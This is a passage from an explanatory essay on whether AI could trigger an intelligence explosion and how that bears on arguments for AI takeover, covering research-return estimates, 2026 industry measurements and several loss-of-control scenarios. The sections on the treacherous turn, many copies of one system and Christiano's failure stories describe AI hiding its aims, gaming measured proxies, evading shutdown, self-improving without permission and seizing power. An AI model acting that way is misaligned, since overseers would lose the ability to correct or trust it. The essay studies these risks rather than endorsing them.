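In these terms, Bostrom's assumption that constant effort goes on doubling a system's capacity amounts to an infinitely large *r*, but an explosion only needs *r* to be above 1. The semiconductor record is evidence against Bostrom's assumption, but it looks favourable to an explosion by this lower standard. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson report similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

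Whether returns to software research are as high is much less certain. The research group Epoch, whose estimates Eth and Davidson use, put *r* at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson's best guess, which also allows for new capabilities, was about 1 to 4.

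They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power, which a software explosion would not have. That growth allowed more and bigger experiments and opened up methods that only work at large scale. Nobody knows how much past software progress came from the researchers and how much from the chips. The range now has 1 near its middle, so the evidence doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The value of *r* must also fall eventually, since there is presumably some limit to what fixed hardware can do.

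A fizzle could still be disruptive. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance at about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that claims like these rest on weak data and badly specified models. It recommends targeted experiments, which seems sensible because the historical data mix the effects of growing computing power and growing numbers of researchers.

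### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad raises five objections to the idea that intelligence will grow explosively for long enough to far surpass that of humans. One is that good ideas get harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. A clever AI would face the same difficulty. But *r* already measures this effect, so the difficulty counts against an explosion only if *r* is below 1, or soon would be.

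He also argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion. The claim that a fast trend will continue over many orders of magnitude is much stronger than the claim that the trend exists. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that rely on an infinite value of *r*, or on *r* staying constant. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a burst that lasts for several doublings and then fades, which may be enough to matter a great deal.

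A third objection is that bottlenecks could limit the speedup. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. In AI research, experiments may be the slow part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A million automated researchers may not achieve much if they have to wait for the same chips.

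It then matters whether more thinking can substitute for more computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck: better software lets each experiment use less compute, small experiments can predict the results of large ones, and careful researchers waste fewer runs on bugs. Training a new system can take months, but companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. These suggestions are plausible, but nobody has tested them at the scale the argument requires.

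Thorstad's next objection is that hardware faces physical limits. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes chips overheat. An intelligence explosion in software would avoid these limits for a time. His last objection, which applies to software too, is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities that drive it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

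In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who support the case for an explosion, equate a thousandfold increase in effective computing power with a jump in capability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. They think software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times, before it reaches physical limits. That would amount to about four such jumps, not ten trillion times the intelligence. Even so, four jumps beyond a system that can already do the work of AI researchers would be a very large change, particularly if they came within a year or two.

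### Three types of intelligence explosion

Most of the argument so far assumes fixed hardware, but a software explosion is only one of the possibilities. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. AI could improve its software, it could design better chips, and, with robots, it could build more of them. They expect people to automate the loops in that order and combine them into three types of explosion:

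| Type | What AI has to improve | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software only | about 3 months to train a model | about 50% |
| AI-technology | software and chip design | many months to put new chips into production | about 75% |
| Full-stack | software, chip design and chip production | years to build factories | about 90% |

These percentages are the three researchers' own judgements. They apply once AI has fully automated the loops, and they leave out regulation, war and other human interruptions.

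A fuller loop is more likely to accelerate because less of it stays fixed. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. Any improvement in the robots' design then pushes *r* above 1, unless raw materials run short. But fuller loops are also slower, so someone could be fairly confident that an explosion will eventually happen and still doubt that it would be sudden. The bottleneck objection is strongest against a sudden software explosion and considerably weaker against one that unfolds over years as new factories are built.

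### What the 2026 measurements show

Companies now use AI in their own research, so people can try to measure the strength of the feedback loop. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the reaction to the report, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code output per person had risen to eight times its earlier level. These figures measure the amount of code, which can increase without a matching increase in good ideas.

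In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company found no sustained twofold speed-up.

OpenAI's figures have a similar gap between use and results. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a company chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Spending could rise because the agents are very useful, or because they are new and the company pays. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

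Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop has to be before AI progress would speed up without any more people or computing power. Better algorithms change how hard the remaining problems are, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search for further algorithms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of new improvements by 0.5%. It also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate by another 0.5%. The total effect is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9%, which is below 1%, so the growth rate falls. If each 1% of capability raised the rate by 0.75% instead, the total would be 1.1% and growth would accelerate by itself.

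Eth and Davidson's condition that *r* must exceed 1 is a special case of this one, in which AI does all of the research. The more general version applies while people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capability must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is too weak by this estimate, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

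The gap between 9 and 15 is less informative than it looks. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They say that bottlenecks in data, computing power or experiments could stop an acceleration early, but that the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figure of 9% also describes the recent past, whereas the argument for an explosion is about what happens when AI does nearly all of the research.

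The start of an intelligence explosion might be hard to recognize. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, much like Yudkowsky's *k*, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. This number can pass the threshold of 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance if companies are buying more chips. Anthropic's failure to find a twofold speed-up is therefore some evidence against a strong feedback loop today, but it isn't evidence that the threshold is far away.

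Another paper from September 2026 lists among its authors the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper says some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Automating such projects would bring the fully automated loop much closer. But Cunningham and colleagues stress that automating research doesn't guarantee acceleration, because automated researchers can also run into diminishing returns or a shortage of chips.

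They also describe a modern version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. AI might improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. Research on algorithms could then accelerate for some time while the rest of the economy changed far less. This would be a real but "narrow" explosion, in which a company might have AI systems that were extraordinary at programming but still poor at running a business.

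## What an intelligence explosion adds to the argument for AI catastrophe

An intelligence explosion would be dangerous only if the machines it produced had bad goals and enough power to act on them. The best-known argument that they would comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks how people could make such an explosion "survivable". It goes roughly like this:

1. An AI can have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. This is the orthogonality thesis.
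2. For most final goals, gaining power is a useful step. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
3. AI will pass quickly from roughly human level to superintelligence.
4. One system will therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage.
5. Unless people solve the alignment problem first, that system's goals will be misaligned.
6. So the system will probably take control of the world and use it for its own ends, which would be an existential catastrophe.

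### Goals and power

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as orthogonal, or at right angles, like the axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a superintelligence could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

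Yudkowsky once hoped that a superintelligence would discover what is right and act on it. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with moral facts, even ones that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine could be a superb planner and still lack that understanding. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that planning skill doesn't require it. But they argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes reflecting on one's own goals, and that such an AI might well give up a monstrous goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical debate, that history offers examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting in this way. That seems right, because an AI that is good at designing weapons is dangerous even if it never reflects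 on its goals.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The sand counter will count more grains if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it gets more cameras and computers. It doesn't have to value survival or wealth for their own sake. But an agent whose goal is to do nothing has no use for resources, and Bostrom notes that an agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several proposed subgoals and found the case plausible for only some of them.

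Neither thesis shows that anyone will build a machine with bad goals, since that depends on which goals training produces. Bales and colleagues describe two known faults in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results. The first is that designers can reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded one system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The second is that a system can learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. One system learned to collect shields as protection against monsters, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters.

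Faults like these don't depend on how fast AI improves. They were also harmless, because neither system could stop people from correcting it. An intelligence explosion matters to the argument because it could make a misaligned system overwhelmingly capable, leave no time for trial and error, put one system far ahead of the rest, and let a system hide its aims until it can win.

### Overwhelming capability

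Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. An intelligence explosion would explain how machines could get that far ahead of us. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence brings dominance. According to *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he argues that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice, but they don't decide what happens to mice. This objection works well against the inference that more intelligence leads directly to control, but less well against a machine that is better than people at the particular things that gave people control, such as science and organisation. Bales and colleagues suggest calling this "supercapability", since the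 argument does not require that there be a single thing called intelligence.

Without an explosion, machines could still become supercapable, but probably later. According to *The Problem*, a restatement of MIRI's case, AI progress does not stop at human level. MIRI also expects superintelligence to follow quickly, but ordinary research could pass the human level in small steps. Bales and colleagues add two ways AI could gain power without superintelligence. Software is easy to copy, so a huge number of capable systems might seize power if they cooperated. People might also give AI power voluntarily, for example by letting it control an army's drones.

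### No time for trial and error

According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it is over within days, perhaps minutes. Nobody could notice a fault, work out its cause and train a better system during a fast takeoff. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contrasts controlling a superintelligence with landing a spacecraft. After a failed landing, the spacecraft's builders can try again with a few more years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, failing to control a superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

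A slower takeoff would restore a good deal of trial and error. Researchers could find faults like the boat's, share what they learned and avoid repeating them. But people don't always know how to fix a fault they can see, and a company might keep selling a faulty system if it was useful enough. Even in a slow takeoff, some system would be the first to have a real chance of taking over. People would be much better prepared for it, but they would have practised only on systems that couldn't take over, which is not quite the same as practising on one that can.

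### One system far ahead

The lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An intelligence explosion could create such an advantage by turning a short lead in time into a large lead in ability. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of the next and both improve at the same rate. If ability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

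Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, invited readers to discuss whether a lead could be decisive. Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest share of world output even if it rose ten-thousandfold. Another reader objected that the team could steal what it did not produce. Christiano thought others were more likely to take a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

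The readers also argued about historical precedents. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, with help from epidemics and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that a machine could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares superintelligence to the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. Von Neumann wanted the United States to use this advantage against the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. It didn't, so the holder of an advantage must also be willing to use it. One of Grace's readers thought that the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, but that an AI that wasn't averse to risk might accept it.

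Without an explosion, a lead of six months would probably stay small. But Bostrom thought the leader could win even without a fast takeoff. A blog summary of his fifth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him as expecting progress to speed up once machines do most of the work of improving themselves, which might give the leader a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued for a similar conclusion from historical cases. In a note added to the post, he says that he then set out to write a better version and realised that his argument had "made a big mistake".

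Without an intelligence explosion, the hardest part of the argument to support is probably the claim that one system would gain a decisive lead. If several laboratories had similar systems, no single system could simply overpower the rest. People could still lose control to all of them together, but that would depend on how much more capable the systems were than people, rather than how much more capable one system was than the others.

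### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, tells a story about how people might come to trust a dangerous AI. Over decades, driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world. It behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out, and it destroys them.

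A misaligned AI that understands its situation has reason to cooperate while people can still shut it down or change its goals. Once it can resist them, that reason disappears. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn. According to *Treacherous Turn*, a post on the Alignment Forum, it comes when a system can achieve more of its goals by force than by cooperating. Until then, researchers would see the same good behaviour from an aligned system and from a misaligned one that was waiting.

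Bostrom describes some stranger versions. An AI might malfunction on purpose, in a way that leads engineers to trust the next system more, if it expects that system to have the same goals. An AI could also betray its sponsor without having planned to from the start. If its goal is to make him happy, it might give him good answers and earn him money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would make him happier still.

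An explosion would help a treacherous turn succeed by shortening the period when systems are clever enough to try deceiving people but not clever enough to manage it. If AI improved gradually, some system would probably try too early and people would catch it. Systems would have the same motive to wait, but people would have years to look for it. How much this helped would depend on what people did after catching a system. If they trained it until they no longer caught it deceiving them, they might have removed the deception or only made it more skillful. The electrode scenario depends even less on an explosion, since an AI could find a new way of satisfying its goal at any speed of progress.

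### How much depends on a jump

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that much of Bostrom's argument depends on a discontinuous jump in AI's abilities. In his analysis, the jump is crucial to the claims that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely therefore depends on the jump too.

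Later writers dropped this assumption. Christiano and Grace still saw misalignment as the source of the danger, but they argued that human values could gradually lose their influence if people used advanced AI throughout the economy before solving alignment. Adamczewski found it unclear whether they would call this an existential risk. Others worried about misuse of AI or war between great powers, dangers that require neither a jump nor misalignment. Adamczewski thought these were rarely existential.

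*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise treats a fast takeoff as Bostrom's main support for a decisive strategic advantage. But *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, has no premise about speed. It combines the two theses about goals with the claim that a superintelligence could take control of all the resources on Earth. It uses self-improvement only as a reason to think that people may create a superintelligence this century. This version is simpler, but it assumes that nobody could stop the machine, which is what the fast takeoff was supposed to explain. Adamczewski's reading seems more useful, because it shows what else someone who doubts a fast takeoff can reasonably doubt.

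Dropping the intelligence explosion from the argument removes a premise that could be wrong, but it can also leave a gap. One entry in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* doesn't require a takeoff. The argument is that people will build highly competent systems that pursue goals on their own, without working out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that these systems will gain power and mostly control the future. If this happens slowly, however, a proponent has to explain why people don't notice the bad goals and correct them while the systems are still weak. Adamczewski thought the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and this explanation is one of the missing details.

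### Fast progress without a jump

Fast progress could provide much of what Bostrom's argument needs from a jump, even if no jump occurs. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

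Christiano expects continuous progress mainly because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Many people are working on AI, and slightly worse versions are worth a lot of money. Technologies tend to improve suddenly when few people have been working on them, or when they don't work at all until every part is in place. Nuclear bombs are an example of the second case, because too little uranium can't sustain a chain reaction.

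People who expect a jump think general intelligence may have a similar threshold. They point out that fairly small changes to ape brains produced a species that could go to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at science or technology, whereas AI developers deliberately improve useful abilities at every stage. This is a good reply to the comparison with apes, but it doesn't rule out a threshold.

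Even without a sudden jump in ability, Christiano expects growth to become hyperbolic. Suppose that doublings of ability take twelve months, then six, then three, and that researchers need three months to find and fix a fault. They can do this four times during the first doubling, twice during the second and once during the third. The fourth doubling takes six weeks, which is too short for even one repair, so trial and error no longer works. A six-month lead also becomes a larger advantage. It makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival when ability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable when it doubles every six weeks.

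Continuous progress would give people warning. In the discussion that Grace ran, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the completely unprepared world of 2014, but he would be quite surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI looked plausible. Someone who rejects the jump but accepts very fast growth later on therefore gives up less of Bostrom's argument than readers of Adamczewski's analysis might think, though how much less depends on whether people use the warning.

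### A jump without self-improvement

AI could also advance suddenly without an intelligence explosion. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give recursive self-improvement and a computing overhang as two reasons why control might pass to machines suddenly. To see how an overhang could arise, suppose the software for human-level AI is very hard to write, and computers keep getting cheaper while people work on it. When someone finally writes it, there might be enough hardware to run a million copies. The world would then go from having no human-level AIs to having a million, without any of them having improved itself.

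Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a jump in what a single system can do. According to AISafety.info, the AI quickly becomes able to apply its abilities in many fields, much as human intelligence turned out to work for physics even though natural selection never trained anyone to do it. Soares thinks the main problem is that the system's alignment would not carry over along with its abilities. A rough parallel in human history is that natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, and people later became clever enough to invent contraception.

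There is some reason to expect abilities to carry over more easily than goals. An engineer with false beliefs about steel learns from it when her bridge falls down, but someone who wants the wrong things gets no comparable correction. Still, human evolution is a single case, and Christiano's reply about the apes also applies to using it as evidence here.

Yudkowsky has moved in the same direction. In 2017 he wrote that he would now talk about how an AI system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation, and would treat recursive self-improvement as only one part of that question. He gave the example of the board game Go, at which programs had recently improved very quickly without anything he would call a seed AI. If such leaps come first, as he now thinks they may, strong evidence of diminishing returns to AI research would be less reassuring than it would have been when he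 mainly feared machines rewriting themselves.

### Two arguments and how they meet

Bales and colleagues treat the danger from power-seeking AI and the Singularity as two separate arguments. For power-seeking to lead to catastrophe, AI systems have to seek power and get it, their power has to be disastrous for people, and people have to build the systems anyway. None of these steps requires AI to improve itself. Companies have an obvious reason not to build such systems, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. But some people may not take the danger seriously, competition encourages companies to rush, and a system may seem safe until after its release.

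The Singularity hypothesis, by which Bales and colleagues mean an intelligence explosion, is a claim about how capable AI systems will become, not what goals they will have. It matters to the argument for catastrophe because an explosion is one way to get supercapable systems, which would be a threat if they were misaligned. People can therefore accept either argument without the other, and each calls for different objections. Thorstad argues for diminishing returns, but this gives no reason to think that AI will have good goals. Müller and Cannon doubt that AI would have monstrous goals, and AI research could continue without slowing down even if they are right.

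The two arguments can still overlap, because an intelligence explosion could either cause power-seeking or result from it. For example, a company might use AI to speed up its own research and, after several generations, have a supercapable system whose goals nobody has checked properly, which then begins to seek power. Power-seeking could also come first. A misaligned system of moderate ability might start improving itself without permission because being more capable would help it achieve its goal, and each improvement would make the next one easier.

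This affects what people would have to do to prevent a catastrophe. The company might start with well-aligned systems and lose alignment along the way, so it would have to check every generation. The moderately capable system is already faulty before the explosion begins, so people could prevent the explosion by correcting or containing the system early.

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that an AI would set off an intelligence explosion for its own purposes. An AI that can't control its improved successor's goals faces its own alignment problem and may prefer not to take the risk. This objection applies only until the AI learns how to solve that problem, and a company could still order the improvements.

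Bales and colleagues also doubt that human reluctance would prevent an explosion for good, because business and military competition reward whoever keeps developing AI and no global organisation has the power to enforce a permanent ban. A natural or man-made disaster might prevent one, but a disaster severe enough to end progress towards superintelligence permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself.

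## How AI could end human control without an intelligence explosion

If AI research runs into diminishing returns, as Thorstad expects, machines could reach roughly human level and pass it in some fields without ever setting off an intelligence explosion. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine learning researcher Krakovna (2015) considered an explosion fairly likely, but she would have expected general AI to be an existential risk even if she had known that an explosion was impossible.

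Krakovna listed six dangers that would remain without an intelligence explosion. Companies and governments would still have reasons to make AI as powerful as they could, and more computers would still help a machine pursue almost any goal. People would also give instructions that leave out things they care about. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible doesn't want it to ignore pedestrians. When researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, it instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. Writing human values into a program is hard, and a machine that understood them perfectly might still not adopt them. A general AI with internet access could also copy itself onto thousands of computers, and people might then be unable to shut it down.

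Most of these dangers are reasons a machine might do harm, but they don't explain how it could defeat people who were trying to stop it. AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, distinguished an intelligence explosion, which starts when AI is sufficiently better than people at building AI, from a decisive strategic advantage, which AI gains when it is sufficiently better than people at shaping the world. Which happens first depends on what machines turn out to be good at. A machine might be mediocre at AI research but excellent at another kind of engineering, or it might find a weakness in human defences that no person would think of. AlexMennen saw no strong reason to assume that taking over the world would be harder for a machine than improving itself.

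This leaves the order open, which is all the post set out to show. AlexMennen also thought machines that hadn't gone through an explosion would be easier to deal with. They would exceed people by a smaller margin, so containment would be more likely to work and a takeover attempt more likely to fail. Several systems would probably reach the same position at about the same time, so people might face many powerful machines instead of one.

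### Many copies of one system

Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, argued in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022) that machines no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for about a year. Karnofsky estimated that several hundred million copies could run as soon as the first human-level system existed.

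The copies would have no bodies, but they could earn money, break into computer systems, and pay or persuade people to act for them. Karnofsky thought that if they had human skills and a population comparable to humanity's, they would threaten civilisation even if none of them was a genius.

Hundreds of millions of tireless AI copies could also do AI research, which is how many writers expect an intelligence explosion to start. This route avoids an explosion only if the research gets harder fast enough, or if people keep the copies from doing it. In either case, there would still be hundreds of millions of copies, though they might remain roughly human in ability for a long time.

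It is less clear why copies of an AI system would work together. They share the same faults, so if one has a reason to turn against people, the others probably do too. But having the same kind of goal doesn't give them a common aim. If each copy wants the highest score for itself, the copies are rivals, just as people who all want money can be. They would also depend on data centres that people own and can switch off, at least until they had secured some of their own. A takeover by copies therefore requires a common aim and some time to prepare unnoticed, as well as large numbers.

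### Giving machines the economy

In Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019), people hand control to AI systems, so the systems don't have to escape. The first of his two stories starts from the fact that it is easier to train a machine to improve something people can measure quickly than something they care about but can't easily measure. For example, a city that wants less crime can train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system might do this by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. If officials notice the underreporting and add a survey of victims, the next system may learn to influence the survey.

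Christiano imagines this happening throughout society. Companies report profits and voters say they are satisfied, but these become increasingly poor measures of how people's lives are going. People could try to change course, but their reasoning would be competing with machines trained to persuade them. They gradually lose influence over the future, without any battle and perhaps without agreeing that anything is wrong.

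This story is more plausible for some goals than for others. People know when their house has been burgled, whatever the crime statistics show. It is easier to mislead them about harms that are delayed, technical or far away, such as a pension fund becoming insolvent in thirty years.

The second story is more violent. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, since companies give more work to systems that do. Some of the systems that people put in charge of factories, markets and weapons might therefore seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. Then a shock occurs, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop cooperating, the damage puts others in situations their training didn't cover, and the failures spread. By this time people may depend on the machines too much to switch them off.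 This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it involves many systems of moderate ability and doesn't require any one of them to have a decisive lead.

Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### When nobody needs people

In both of Christiano's stories, the machines have the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

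"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy something. The other is that these systems can't work without people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, so companies make things that workers want. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave many of them a reason to educate their citizens and extend the vote. Even the spread of harmful ideas was limited, because a culture that ruined its people tended to disappear with them.

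AI could remove this dependence one task at a time. A company that insists on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors that let machines decide. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes machines more necessary. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers would be doing well until shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

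Culture could change in a similar way. Machines already write songs and stories, and more and more people describe them as close friends. If machines also came to choose and pass on most of what people read, ideas could spread because machines handled them easily, whether or not those ideas benefited people. An ideology that harmed its human followers would no longer need many of them in order to persist.

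People might try to protect themselves by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money. But the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, and it might use AI to watch and persuade them. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures would reinforce each other. They say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

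AI could disempower people in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or government payments, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even food, energy and land, because machines can use these resources more profitably. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to the second outcome in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. On this analysis, much of the work of preventing that outcome is outside the laboratory, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs.

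Governments rarely ignore pensioners, which suggests that people can keep power without working. But pensioners rely on laws enforced by younger people, who expect to grow old themselves. Machines that enforced the law would have no such stake in it. Countries with large oil revenues are a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of these countries are not very democratic. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but not that they would survive if the government no longer needed its citizens for anything.

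### Many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative risk. In the second type, smaller harms from AI weaken society over many years, until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse permanently.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and people no longer trust any source of information enough to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No superintelligence is involved, and none of the earlier harms would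 have been an existential threat by itself.

Critics such as Gebru think that the fear of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of those harms are early stages of an existential catastrophe, so reducing them helps prevent one. She recommends centralised control of advanced AI to address the decisive risk. For the accumulative risk, she wants many separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system.

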